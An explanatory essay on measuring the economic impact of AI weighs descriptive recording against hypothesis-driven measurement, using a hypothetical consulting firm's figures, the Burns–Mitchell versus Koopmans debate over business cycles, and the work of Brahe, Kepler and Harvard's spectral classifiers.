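# Measuring the impact of AI: when to start with description and when to start with a hypothesis

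## What AI impact measurement covers and how the two approaches differ

AI impact measurement is the study of how using AI changes the way people work, how much they produce, who gets hired, how research proceeds and what goes wrong. Economists, statistical agencies, AI companies, employers and safety researchers all do it, with different data and often different ideas of what they are counting.

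Anyone measuring the impact of AI must choose early between two approaches. They can record widely what happens and look for patterns afterwards, or start from a hypothesis (say, that an AI tool helps new staff more than experienced staff) and collect only the data needed to test it. The choice depends partly on which effect of AI they want to measure, since "impact" covers several.

### Five things that go by the name of impact

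Suppose a consulting firm whose 100 staff write reports for clients gives everyone an AI assistant in January. In June a director wants to know what difference it has made. That question could mean any of five things, and the firm would need different records to answer each.

| Object | What it is | What the firm would count |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the AI system can do in a test | The assistant completes 30 of 50 sample tasks to a manager's satisfaction |
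| Adoption | Whether people use it at all | 40 of the 100 staff used it in June |
| Usage | How much they use it, and for what | Those 40 used it on 300 reports, mostly to draft summaries |
| Uplift | How much more people achieve with it than they would without it | Each user finishes about two extra reports a month |
| Wider impact | What follows for everyone else | Managers spend longer checking reports, the firm hires fewer juniors, a rival cuts its prices |

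You can't infer much about AI adoption from capability, or about usage from adoption. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), which pairs a test of AI agents on occupational tasks with an analysis of real chats, found that adoption was lower than the share of test scenarios an agent could complete correctly, though the chats came from older models. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, reports that about 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week.

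Heavy usage does not always mean uplift either. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 7,137 office workers, half of whom received Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The workers used Copilot most often in video meetings, but the time they spent in meetings did not change, and the clear time saving was in email. Uplift for one person can also mean more work for another. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose engineers roughly doubled their output of code changes with AI, and found that each reviewer then had about twice as many changes to check.

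### Descriptive and theory-driven measurement

Descriptive measurement means recording what happens, broadly and repeatedly, without first choosing a causal hypothesis to test. For example, the consulting firm could log every use of the assistant, month after month, with the type of task and the user's job. Theory-driven measurement means collecting the data needed to test a stated hypothesis or to estimate a quantity in a stated model. If a partner at the firm suspects that the assistant only moves work from the people who write reports to the people who check them, she needs writing hours and checking hours for the same set of reports, and can ignore nearly everything else.

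The two approaches differ in how people choose their data, which is easy to confuse with what they do with the data afterwards. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, sort the uses of data into description (a quantitative summary of some feature of the world), prediction (mapping known features to unknown ones) and counterfactual prediction (working out what would have happened had the world been different), which causal questions require. Descriptive measurement often feeds description and theory-driven measurement often feeds causal work, but there are exceptions. He and colleagues, for example, estimated a causal effect from records that the software company already kept for its own purposes.

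The two approaches are also the ends of a scale, because even a simple count requires a decision about what to include. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. In November 2025 it changed the wording to cover any business function, and the figure rose to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) points out that adoption had not suddenly surged. Firms were now reporting AI use in marketing, administration and finance, which the old question had missed. Even the original yes-or-no count had depended on an assumption about where in a firm AI would be used.

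According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, philosophers of science now broadly agree that measurements need some minimal theory about the thing measured before they can serve as evidence, since otherwise no one could interpret the instrument's reading. The descriptive and hypothesis-led approaches therefore differ by degree. A broad log with a dozen task categories is towards the descriptive end, and a trial with one outcome fixed in advance is towards the hypothesis-led end. A survey with a few extra questions based on a hunch falls somewhere between.

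### Three stages where theory can enter

*Measurement in the Age of AI* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a lecture for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, divides measurement into the stages of discovery, construct definition and observation. The lecture is about using AI as a measurement tool, a cheap way to turn text and images into data, but the stages apply equally well to measuring AI's own effects.

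Discovery is deciding which features of the world are worth measuring. Theory and earlier research have usually guided it, which works when people understand the problem well, but researchers may then look only for what they already know how to name. They can instead choose a procedure, such as a program that groups similar documents, and see what it finds. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), the review that accompanies the lecture, gives an example from the economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, who trained a model to predict from defendants' mug shots whether judges would detain them before trial. Their procedure then named two features that nobody had listed, "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced", and both held up on data that the procedure had not used. Checking on fresh data guards against false discoveries, wherever the idea came from. At the consulting firm,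 a program that sorted a thousand anonymised chats might show that staff rehearse difficult client calls with the assistant, a use nobody had listed.

Construct definition turns a named concept into a rule for what counts as an instance of it, such as whether asking the assistant to soften an email counts as rehearsing. Theory matters most at this step. When a concept is not directly observable, Dell and Rambachan recommend an old method from psychology, which is to write down what the concept should go along with and what it should be distinct from, then check. For example, rehearsal should rise in the days before client meetings, and it should not simply track how much email a person writes. An AI model can quickly draft many definitions, but it cannot determine which one answers the researcher's question.

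Some concepts, such as "health" and "poverty", can't be captured by a single definition. *A Theory of Measurement* (Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller, 2016) calls these *Ballung* concepts, after a German word for a congested urban area with no clear edge. "Productivity" at a consulting firm seems to be another. The paper describes three ways to measure such concepts. Researchers can measure one precise feature, such as reports finished, but this loses much of the concept's meaning. They can publish a table of indicators, such as reports, errors and client ratings, but this makes comparisons hard. Or they can combine the indicators into one index number, which is an attempt at a compromise.

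Observation means applying the rule at scale, for example with a classifier (a program that assigns each record to a category) that labels every chat as rehearsal or not. Theory matters less at this stage because the definition is already settled, but the choice of model and the wording of its instructions can still introduce errors. Researchers usually check for these by having people apply the rule to a sample and comparing the results. Dell and Rambachan's slides cite a replication of 37 labelling tasks from 21 social-science studies, in which even the best language models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses.

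A project can therefore be exploratory at one stage and rely on a theory at another. For example, the firm that used a program to find "rehearsal" still needed a theory of rehearsal to count it.

### Four terms, with the firm's numbers

Suppose the firm also counts how many reports each person finishes in a month.

| | Autumn, before the assistant | June, with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 40 staff who use it | 12 each | 15 each |
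| 60 staff who do not | 8 each | 9 each |

The users were already well ahead in the autumn, so the June figures alone, 15 against 9, don't show that the assistant raises output by two thirds. This is a **selection effect**, a distortion that arises because the people or tasks observed differ from those left out. It can be large. At the company that He and colleagues studied, engineers who took up AI early had been producing nearly two standard deviations more than the others before they started using it.

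The manager might instead compare the users' 15 reports with their own earlier 12 and get a 25% increase. That ignores the fact that non-users also improved, perhaps because June is a busy month. The manager needs the **counterfactual**, what would have happened without the thing being studied. If the users would have gained one report anyway, as their colleagues did, the counterfactual is 13 and the uplift is two reports, or about 15%. Statisticians write the average effect as E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) is a person's output with the assistant, Y(0) is the same person's output without it, and E is the average over everyone being studied. The effect is hard to measure because only one of the two outputs ever occurs for each person.

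The 15% is still a guess because it assumes that, without AI, users would have grown by one report, as non-users did. For non-users, that was growth of one eighth. If users would also have grown by an eighth, the counterfactual is 13.5 reports and the uplift drops to 11%. The four numbers in the table aren't enough to show which assumption is right, a problem researchers call identification.

An **estimand** is the exact quantity a study aims to estimate. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) argue in *What Is Your Estimand?* that every quantitative study should state one, defined independently of any statistical model. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, a guide for anthropologists that builds on their work, divides the estimand into two parts: a quantity for each unit (such as a person or household) and a target population. The answer depends on the population chosen. If the gain is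 two reports per user, the gain per licence is only 0.8, because 60 of the 100 licences are unused. The director who pays for the licences wants the per-licence figure, while someone judging whether the tool helps the people who use it wants the per-user figure. Similarly, in the Copilot experiment, being given the assistant saved workers an average of 1.3 hours of email a week, while using it regularly saved 3.6.

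Purely descriptive claims also have estimands, and selection can bias them just as easily, as *Towards a unified approach to formal "risk of bias" assessments* (2026) explains. If the firm polls its staff and only 50 reply, 35 of them users, the estimated adoption rate is 70%, although the true rate is 40%.

The **denominator** is the number of people, uses or hours among which the counted events could have happened. Suppose staff write 300 reports with the assistant and 840 without it, and clients complain about 6 of the first group and 21 of the second. The complaint rates are 2% and 2.5%, so the reports written with the assistant drew complaints slightly less often. Different denominators also explain why published adoption figures look inconsistent. Allen compares three surveys from late 2025, which found that 18% of US firms had adopted AI, 41% of workers used generative AI at work,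 and 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI. All three can be roughly right, because firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but only about 27% of employment, and large firms are more likely to adopt AI.

### Where the evidence comes from

- **Product logs** are the records that AI companies and employers keep of each use, detailed about what people did with the tool and usually silent about what they would have done without it.
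- **Surveys** ask firms or workers whether and how they use AI, and depend heavily on wording and on who replies.
- **Trials** give AI to some people or tasks at random and withhold it from others, so that the comparison group supplies the counterfactual.
- **Administrative records** are files that organisations keep for other reasons, such as payrolls, tax returns or a company's history of code changes.
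- **Incident reports** are accounts of failures and harms, mostly with no denominator.
- **National statistics** are the official totals for output, prices and employment; Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect the current framework to struggle to capture AI's full effect.

Babina (2026) argues in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that datasets on firms and AI capture different things, such as inventing AI and using it, and can therefore lead to different conclusions.

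### Why the order of work matters

Whether researchers describe or test first matters mainly because money, access and time are limited. A firm may agree to share its logs but refuse to withhold a tool from half its staff, or it may agree to only one trial. The Copilot experiment needed 66 large firms to maintain a random assignment for six months.

AI also changes faster than many ways of measuring it. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, notes that the AI questions in the Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey covered use from 2020 to 2022 and that the results came out in autumn 2024. Almost all of the period covered was before the release of ChatGPT. He and colleagues saw three major model releases within six months of their study window.

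Some evidence also has to be collected at the time. If the consulting firm has no record of how many reports people wrote in the autumn, it cannot find out in June, and once all 100 staff use the assistant it has no non-users left to compare them with. Memory is a poor substitute. Goldschlag expects firms' own judgements of what AI did for them to become less useful over time, as they reorganise around it and can no longer separate its effects from those of the reorganisation. He and his colleagues had good records of output back to January 2024 only because the company's code system kept them anyway. But the logs of AI use did not record which model each engineer was using, so the researchers could not tell when anyone had switched to a newer one.

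## Deciding whether description can answer the question

Before collecting data, it helps to write the question as one sentence and ask whether a complete and accurate record of what is happening would answer it. At the consulting firm, good logs would answer "Which teams use the assistant, and for what?" But the answer to "Should we train the other 60 people to use it?" depends on how much those people would gain, which logs of current use don't show.

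Economists argued about this in the late 1940s, over booms and slumps. One group had spent years recording how economies rise and fall, and had put off explaining why. Their critic replied that a government could not use records collected this way to decide what to do.

### What Burns and Mitchell recorded

In 1946 Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American institute, published *Measuring Business Cycles*, a book on the recurrent swings between expansion and contraction. Economists of the time variously blamed these swings on the weather, the emotions of business people, innovation, saving and the banks.

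In *Working Plans*, the opening chapter of their book, Burns and Mitchell (1946) explain why they wanted to observe past business cycles closely before trying again to account for them. They complained that theorists tended to devise a plausible explanation first and leave the checking to others. Some theories also relied on things nobody could observe, such as a "normal" state of trade. Burns and Mitchell still planned to use the theories throughout as hunches about what to look at, and to suspend judgement on which was right until they had a clear view of the whole.

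They defined a business cycle as an expansion in many economic activities at about the same time, followed by an equally general contraction and a revival, with the whole cycle lasting from one year to ten or twelve years. No single statistic can show a cycle defined this way, so they analysed 1,277 data series, including output, prices, wages, interest rates and share trading. About three quarters of the series were American, and the rest were British, German and French.

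The second chapter, *Preliminary Sketch of the Statistical Analysis*, demonstrates the method's four steps on American production of coke, the fuel for blast furnaces, from 1914 to 1933.

1. Remove the seasonal ups and downs from the monthly figures.
2. Find the series' own highs and lows, which mark its **specific cycles**. Coke had five, the first running from a low in November 1914 to a high in July 1918 and a new low in May 1919.
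3. Fix the **reference dates**, the months in which the economy as a whole turned. Mitchell (1951), in *Our Methods of Measuring Cyclical Behavior*, describes how the NBER began with the dates that journalists and earlier statisticians had proposed, looked for months in which the highs or lows of many series clustered, and chose a turning point within each cluster. The American list ran from December 1854 to 1938.
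4. Cut the series at the reference dates, express each month as a percentage of the average for its cycle, divide every cycle into nine stages, and average each stage across all the cycles.

Step four puts tons, dollars and share prices on one scale. For coke it gave these averages:

| Stage of the general business cycle | Coke output, as % of the cycle's average |
|---|---|
| I (opening low) | 77 |
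| II, III, IV (expansion) | 91, 105, 117 |
| V (high) | 127 |
| VI, VII, VIII (contraction) | 121, 106, 79 |
| IX (closing low) | 71 |

Coke output typically rose by about two thirds in an expansion and then lost all of the gain. On average it peaked in almost exactly the same month as the economy, but in one cycle it peaked eight months early and in another seven months late.

This was good description, and it revealed regularities that nobody could have been sure of beforehand. Mitchell reports that more than 95% of some 830 American monthly and quarterly series had cycles of their own, and that about an eighth of the American series, such as bankruptcies and idle freight cars, moved in the opposite direction to the economy. But the coke table doesn't show why coke output falls or what would stop it from falling.

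### Koopmans's objections

Tjalling Koopmans belonged to the Cowles Commission, a research group in Chicago that wanted to represent the economy as a system of equations. In *Measurement Without Theory* (1947), his review of the book, he accepted that patient recording had worked in astronomy, where the regularities Kepler found prepared the way for Newton's laws. But he gave three reasons why economists shouldn't expect the same success.

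**Choosing what to measure.** Burns and Mitchell used seven American series, among them pig iron output, orders for railway freight cars, and share prices, to find out whether business cycles had changed over the decades. They defended the choice briefly, saying that theorists stressed these processes and that the records were long. Koopmans replied that a series is relevant only in light of some idea about what causes fluctuations and whom they hurt. Large swings in the interest rate on short-term loans, for instance, might not matter if employment held steady. He also disliked the way Burns and Mitchell computed much the same measures for every series. They had noticed that manufacturers' stocks of raw materials tend to rise in booms while their stocks of finished goods tend to fall. An economist would want to know what manufacturers were thinking, but Burns and Mitchell went on to discuss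 formal rules for classifying a series as moving with the cycle or against it.

This is probably the weakest of Koopmans's objections, since theory had guided Burns and Mitchell's choice of series. Fucidji and Neris point out in *Another look at Wesley C. Mitchell's Economic Methodology*, a paper sympathetic to Mitchell, that the two men had studied nine theories of the business cycle before selecting their variables. Koopmans did show that they kept the theory in the background, where readers could not check it. Burns and Mitchell wrote that puzzles in the data had guided their selection as much as theoretical writing had.

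**Predicting the effect of a policy.** Suppose that coke output and coke prices fall together in every slump. This pattern depends on how steelmakers buy coke and how coke producers sell it. If the government subsidises the producers, their behaviour changes and the pattern may no longer hold. Koopmans criticised Burns and Mitchell for studying the economy as if nobody could observe the behaviour behind such patterns. He wanted economists to write a separate "structural" equation for each behaviour and work out whether the data were enough to estimate each one. He called a regularity that nobody has traced to underlying behaviour "an instrument of unknown reliability" and said it was no help in judging a proposed policy.

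Newton could draw on Galileo's experiments as well as on Kepler's regularities, but economists can't vary one cause at a time in a whole economy. They do know something about why people buy, sell and hire, and Koopmans thought it perverse not to use that knowledge. This is his strongest objection because more careful recording does not answer it.

Economies are subject to random shocks whose effects accumulate, so cycles can differ a great deal in length and height even if nothing fundamental has changed. To tell a real change from chance, a researcher needs some assumption about how chance affects the data. Burns and Mitchell made no definite assumption about this, and they lost information by reducing long monthly records to a few cycles. For coke, they reduced 240 monthly figures to five cycles. They found surprisingly little change in the behaviour of cycles over a period in which the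 economy had changed enormously, and Koopmans suspected that their choice of measures was part of the reason.

He also found a bias in the averages. Burns and Mitchell marked a cycle's peak where the figures were highest and its trough where they were lowest, so chance blips raised the average peak and deepened the average trough. The typical cycle then looked like a sharp triangle even if the true movement was a smooth wave. The shape mattered because a smooth wave suggests an economy swinging around an equilibrium, while a triangle suggests one that keeps moving in one direction until it hits a limit.

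Koopmans admitted that his alternative requires assumptions that researchers often can't test on the same data, so their conclusions are only as good as those assumptions.

### Vining's defence

Mitchell died in October 1948 without replying. Rutledge Vining, a junior member of the NBER's research staff, answered for him in the same journal in May 1949. Fucidji and Neris quote the exchange at length.

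Vining mainly objected that Koopmans had judged Burns and Mitchell as though they were testing a hypothesis, when they were looking for one. He thought that elaborate methods of estimation are useful once researchers have defined their quantities and proposed a relation between them, but only get in the way before then. He assumed that any discerning observer has some theory in mind, and thought the real disagreement was about what to study. Koopmans began with individual consumers and firms. Vining thought that an economy, like an organism, might behave in ways that nobody could deduce from its members, in which case economists would have to observe the whole economy before they could theorise about it. He added that Koopmans had prescribed the mathematical form of a good theory but supplied little economic content and no evidence that the approach worked.

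Koopmans replied that economists are better placed than physicists once were, because they are "molecules" of economic life themselves and can question the others. He also insisted that a hypothesis must be compared with clearly stated alternatives, since otherwise nobody can tell whether it is better. Vining asked in his rejoinder for evidence that structural equations are stable. Unstable equations would have the same defect as the regularities that Koopmans distrusted.

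Vining was right about discovery but said much less about policy. He doubted that usefulness to policymakers was the right standard and mostly stopped there. Even Fucidji and Neris think he missed the point, because Koopmans was asking for theories that could predict, and a government needs predictions to choose between policies.

### What became of the two programmes

Economists mostly sided with Koopmans. Fucidji and Neris write that the Cowles Commission gained funding and prestige after the dispute, while Mitchell's school of economics shrank to a few scattered individuals. They also note that the Commission had no body of results at the time showing that its approach was better, and that its researchers soon moved from data towards pure theory.

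The reference dates stayed in use after the argument ended. The NBER still dates the turning points of the American economy, as the encyclopedia entry *Business Cycle* explains, and economists with quite different theories of recessions use the same dates. For example, the NBER dates the pandemic recession from February to April 2020, and economists can accept those dates while disagreeing about what ended the recession.

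Economists also returned to some of the patterns that Burns and Mitchell stressed. According to a later survey, *Measuring Business Cycles: A Modern Perspective*, many of the models that followed their work tracked a single total, such as national output, and ignored the way that many series move together. Later statistical models captured this joint movement by extracting one common factor from a large set of series.

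Large structural models did worse, and their failures showed that starting from a theory is no safeguard if the theory is wrong. By the 1970s governments and central banks were using systems of many equations to forecast the effects of policy, and these forecast poorly when inflation and unemployment rose together. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that people change their behaviour when they expect policy to change, so equations estimated under the old policy stop holding under the new one. Fucidji and Neris call it a historical irony that this argument is close to Koopmans's own objection to Burns and Mitchell. *T. C. Koopmans Demolishes the Phillips Curve as a Guide to Policy*, a post on the blog Uneasy Money, uses the 1947 review to criticise policymakers' reliance on the observed tendency of inflation to be low when unemployment is high. In 1980 Christopher Sims added that many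 of the assumptions needed to estimate the big models had no real justification.

### Identification: one set of counts, two accounts

Koopmans's point about policy applies to counts of AI use. Suppose a survey of 100 programmers and 100 writers finds that 60 of the programmers and 40 of the writers use AI. Even if everyone replied and told the truth, these counts alone don't explain why more of the programmers use it.

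One explanation for why programmers use AI more than writers is that people take it up where it helps them most, and programmers who use it get 30% more done while writers get only 10% more done. Another is that the tools reached programmers first and writers are still catching up, but every user in both jobs gets 20% more done. An employer wants to know what would happen if 20 more writers started using AI.

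| | Use follows the gain | Programmers started earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers using AI | 60 | 60 |
| Writers using AI | 40 | 40 |
| Gain for a programmer who uses it | 30% | 20% |
| Gain for a writer who uses it | 10% | 20% |
| Extra output if 20 more writers use it | 20 × 10% = the output of 2 writers | 20 × 20% = the output of 4 writers |

If the licences and training cost as much as three writers, the employer should buy them if the second account is true but not if the first is. The survey fits both accounts perfectly, and so would a survey of 200,000 people that found the same 60% and 40%. The consulting firm's manager faced the same identification problem when comparing June with the autumn. Burns and Mitchell warned that an investigator whose facts fit one hypothesis should check that they do not fit others equally well.

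(The sum assumes that new users would gain as much as existing ones. If individual writers also took up AI according to how much it helped them, the next 20 would gain less than 10%, and two writers' worth of output is the most the employer could hope for under the first account.)

To tell the two accounts apart, the employer needs a measurement for which they predict different results. If writers are only late to adopt AI, their use should climb towards 60 over the next year or so. If use follows the gain, it should stay near 40. A second survey would help a little, but new models come out often, and a rise could also mean that one had made AI more useful to writers, which is consistent with use following the gain. A more direct test is to measure the gain itself, for example by giving AI to 20 writers picked at random from the 60 who lack it and comparing their output with that of the other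 40. The employer would be unlikely to collect those figures without first having the two accounts in mind.

### The case for plain description

A company that sells writing software, or a union that wants to know how many of its members already work with AI, may still need exactly the counts of 60 and 40.

In his 2012 article "Mere Description", the political scientist John Gerring argued that social scientists should treat description as a task in its own right, rather than as second-rate work valued mainly as a preliminary to causal research. He defined a descriptive argument as one that answers "what" questions, including when, by whom and in what manner, and a causal argument as one that answers "why" questions. His defense goes further than that of Vining, who had defended description largely as the early stage of a science that would later test its hypotheses.

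For AI, the case for description is also practical. In *Measuring AI's Economic Impact*, a newspaper column from October 2025, the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle called for systematic data collection. Coyle (2025) wrote that research on AI was expanding quickly but some of the most basic facts were missing, including how many companies use generative AI, in which sectors and for what purposes, which firms have deployed AI agents, and who in those firms uses them. She compared her contemporaries to the Victorians, who learned more about the effects of railways and the telegraph from the novels of Dickens and George Eliot than from official statistics.

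The US Census Bureau widened its question about firms' AI use the following month, which partly answered her first question. Her other questions are also about what, how many and where, and even a clever test of a single hypothesis would not answer them. For example, a trial might show that AI speeds up insurance clerks by 15% without measuring how many of them have it.

Coyle also listed the figures she wanted, drawing on her work with Poquiz. They include the energy and data AI uses, shifts in the labour market, adoption of AI agents, how people spend their time at home and at work, and changes in the mix of industries and the organisation of firms. Koopmans would have noticed some theory in this list. Someone who collects time-use diaries presumably expects AI to change how people spend their time, and someone who tracks how firms are organised presumably expects AI to change that too.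 A statistical agency can still collect these figures, but it has reason to write down why it chose each one, so that others can see what it left out.

Even with every figure on Coyle's list in hand, economists could still disagree about how fast the economy would have grown without AI.

### A test to apply

As a rule of thumb, description can answer questions of what, how much and where, while questions of why and what if also need a hypothesis and data chosen to test it. But some questions worded as "how much" are what-if questions, such as "How much has AI raised our output?", which depends on what output would have been without AI.

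It is safer to imagine that the recording is finished and every figure is correct, and then to ask whether two sensible people who accept all of it could still disagree about the answer. For the consulting firm:

| Question | Could they still disagree? |
|---|---|
| Which teams used the assistant most in June? | No |
| How many more reports do users write than non-users? | No |
| How many more reports do users write because of the assistant? | Yes, since the users were already ahead in the autumn |
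| Why do 60 people not use it? | Yes, since a lack of training and a lack of need would leave the same logs |
| What would happen if the firm made everyone use it? | Yes |

For the first two questions, the firm should record carefully and stop there. For the others, it should write out the rival answers and look for data that would distinguish between them before spending more on logs.

Forecasts are harder to classify. If the number of users has grown by five a month since January, a manager can reasonably guess next month's figure from the trend without knowing why anyone uses the assistant. The guess depends on the causes of the trend staying the same. If the supplier announces that the price will double in October, the manager's question about October becomes a "what if" question, which the manager can't answer from the trend.

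## Choosing what to record: two cases from astronomy

Sometimes a question needs a hypothesis and nobody has a good one yet. The consulting firm might suspect that the assistant is changing how junior staff learn the job, but have no definite idea how. It still has to decide what to record now, because it can't collect June's data later.

Astronomers have at least twice started by recording what they saw and ended up with a theory. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets for decades before Johannes Kepler used his records to work out the shape of a planet's orbit. Three centuries later, a group at Harvard College Observatory sorted 225,300 stars by the appearance of their light, before anyone knew why the stars looked different. Both cases are good arguments for recording first, but their success depended on conditions that AI use mostly doesn't meet.

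### Brahe's positions

In August 1563, when he was 16, Brahe watched Jupiter pass close to Saturn. Astronomers had two sets of tables for predicting such events. One was based on Ptolemy's ancient system, which put the Earth at the centre, and the other on Copernicus's newer system, which put the Sun there. According to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Tycho Brahe* (2008), the Ptolemaic tables were out by about a month and the Copernican ones by a few days. Brahe later saw this as the turning point of his career.

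From 1576 to 1597, Tycho Brahe ran an observatory on the island of Hven, partly funded by the Danish king. From 1581 he held about 85 night-time observing sessions a year, according to lecture notes from Tufts University. He had no telescope, so he built very large sighting instruments, repeated his measurements and trained observers to check one another.

Astronomers measure positions in the sky as angles, often in minutes of arc. A minute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 30 minutes across. Brahe concluded that his observations were accurate to 2 minutes. According to the Tufts notes, he usually achieved that and fairly consistently stayed within 4. The historian Thomas Kuhn also puts the accuracy of Brahe's planetary positions at about 4 minutes, more than twice as good as that of the best ancient ones.

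Less accurate observations would have been enough to show that the existing tables were wrong. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus*, which goes through Brahe's notebooks, shows that in August 1593 the Ptolemaic tables put Mars more than 5 degrees ahead of where Brahe saw it, and the Copernican tables put it more than 4 degrees behind. Brahe also abandoned the custom of observing planets only at a few key points, the main one for Mars being opposition, when the Earth lies between the planet and the Sun.

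### Kepler's eight minutes

Kepler joined Brahe in Prague in about 1600, and Brahe died the following year. Kepler then spent four years on the orbit of Mars. This was a lucky assignment because, according to MacTutor's *Kepler's Planetary Laws*, Mars is the only planet whose path can be distinguished from a circle without a telescope.

Kepler began by trying to make the traditional theory work as well as possible. Tufts University's lecture notes *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014) follow his work step by step.

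1. Kepler assumed that Mars moves in a circle, with the Sun some way from the centre. He also assumed a third point, the equant, from which Mars would appear to move at a steady rate. Ptolemy had put the centre of the circle exactly midway between the other two points, but Kepler left its position open.
2. He assembled 12 oppositions, ten from Brahe's years and two later ones. At opposition Mars lies in the same direction from the Earth as from the Sun, which simplifies the geometry.
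3. He picked four of the 12 and adjusted the model by trial and error until it fitted them. This took about 70 attempts.
4. He tested the result on the other eight. The average error was about 50 seconds of arc, less than one minute, and the largest was just over 2 minutes.

The model now predicted directions as well as Brahe could measure them. Kepler then checked it against the distance from Mars to the Sun, which he had not used to build it. He worked out this distance from the triangle formed by the Sun, the Earth and Mars. The distances put the centre of the circle near Ptolemy's midpoint, but Kepler's model had it about 0.6 of the way from the Sun to the equant. When he moved the centre to the midpoint, the predicted directions were wrong by up to 8 minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's width.

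Kepler concluded that at least one of his assumptions, the circle and the equant, was wrong. His reason, quoted by Kepler's Discovery in *Kepler's "Vicarious Hypothesis"*, was that "the observations used are not false." Ptolemy had not claimed to measure more finely than 10 minutes, so an astronomer with Ptolemy's data would have had no grounds to reject the corrected model. Kepler knew roughly how large Brahe's errors were, and 8 minutes was well beyond them. Observations bad enough to explain an 8-minute miss would also have been unlikely to agree with the first model to within about 2 minutes, as the eight test oppositions did.

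### From the circle to the ellipse

Kepler gave up the equant first. He believed the Sun drives the planets, so a planet should move more slowly when it is farther from it. He turned this into a rule that a line from the Sun to Mars sweeps out equal areas in equal times. For each orbit he tried, he compared the predicted directions with those from his first model, which was false but gave accurate directions.

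| Orbit, with the equal-areas rule | Error about an eighth of the way round | Error about three eighths of the way round |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | +8 min 21 sec | −8 min 1 sec |
| Narrower oval | −8 min | +7½ min |

The two sets of errors were almost equal and opposite, so the true orbit had to lie about halfway between the two shapes. That halfway shape is an ellipse only 0.43% narrower than it is long. Kepler used it to predict 28 of Brahe's observations of Mars. The average error was under 3 arcminutes and the largest was under 6, while the older tables had been wrong by 4 or 5 degrees.

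According to MacTutor, Kepler built up the curve of the orbit geometrically and then proved that it was an ellipse, rather than choosing an ellipse and checking it against the observations. Newton later remarked that Kepler had only guessed the ellipse. Kepler did have more confidence in it than the data justified, because an orbit very slightly different from an ellipse would have fitted almost as well. He was convinced by a mistaken physical explanation in which magnetism pushed and pulled the planets.

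### What was theory and what was not

Koopmans began his attack on Burns and Mitchell with Brahe and Kepler, in a passage that Hendry and Morgan (1995) reprint in *'Measurement without Theory' Debate*. He pointed out that they had started with models of the planets that later proved partly wrong. But he also called Kepler's success a triumph for gathering facts before theories, or independently of them. The history better supports his point that they started with models.

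Brahe had theories in mind throughout. In 1582 he compared the distances of Mars and the Sun, and the result contradicted Ptolemy. He also looked for the small yearly shift in the stars that a moving Earth should cause, found none, and took this as evidence that the Earth stands still. As a young man in Augsburg he had argued with the French scholar Petrus Ramus, who wanted an astronomy without hypotheses. They agreed only that accurate new observations had to come before explanations.

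Kepler came to Brahe looking for data to support his theory that the five regular solids, such as the cube, fit between the spheres of the planets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johannes Kepler*, Brahe's observations forced Kepler to give up part of it. Tufts University's *Kepler's Planetary System and the Rudolphine Tables* (2014) describes Kepler's method as starting from the theories of Ptolemy, Copernicus and Brahe and treating the discrepancies between those theories and the observations as evidence.

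Some steps needed much more theory than others:

| Step | What the astronomer had to assume |
|---|---|
| Measure the angle between Mars and a star | Nothing about orbits |
| Correct for the atmosphere and for the observer's place on the Earth | The distance to the Sun, which Brahe greatly underestimated (the corrections were wrong by up to 1½ minutes) |
| Work out the Earth's own path | Mars orbits the Sun and is back in the same place every 687 days |
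| Work out the shape of Mars's orbit | Mars moves more slowly when it is further from the Sun |

The first row shows why Brahe's records outlasted his beliefs. He thought the Earth stood still, and Kepler used Brahe's angles to argue that it moves. Kepler even did some of the calculations in all three systems. Theory influenced which nights Brahe observed and how much effort he put in, but someone who thought he was wrong could still use his records.

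Records of AI use can meet the same standard. If the consulting firm logs when each report was started and finished, people who disagree about the assistant can all use the log. A log of each user's estimate of "hours saved by AI" would already include the users' own judgments of how much time the assistant saves.

### The Harvard letters

When a prism spreads a star's light into a spectrum, dark lines appear at particular colours. By the 1860s physicists could match many of these lines to chemical elements. The Italian astronomer Angelo Secchi sorted the spectra of at least 4,000 stars into a few classes by eye (Maíz Apellániz, Negueruela and Caballero, 2024, *Spectral classification*). At Harvard, Edward Pickering's group photographed the spectra instead.

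Their first catalogue, in 1890, covered 10,351 stars, and Williamina Fleming did most of the classifying. She labelled the classes with letters in order of the strength of their hydrogen lines, starting with A for the strongest, and used Q for objects that fitted no other class. *Advances in Spectral Classification* (2010) explains that this ranking worked badly because the stars' colours and other lines varied irregularly along it.

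The Harvard group rearranged the letters until the other lines and the colours also changed smoothly. Annie Jump Cannon settled the order in 1901. By then several of the original letters had been dropped, and the main classes ran O, B, A, F, G, K, M. Photographs from a telescope in Peru helped her, because the southern sky has many O stars and the 1890 catalogue had contained only one. In 1910 Pickering travelled to an international meeting in California, hoping that other observatories would adopt the scheme. He wrote in his diary that it would "probably be the system of the world", according to *The Spectrum of He+ as a Proving Ground for Bohr's Model* (2024). Cannon and Pickering published the Henry Draper Catalogue of 225,300 stars between 1918 and 1924. It filled nine volumes, according to *Karl Schwarzschild, Annie J. Cannon, and Cornelis Easton* (2021).

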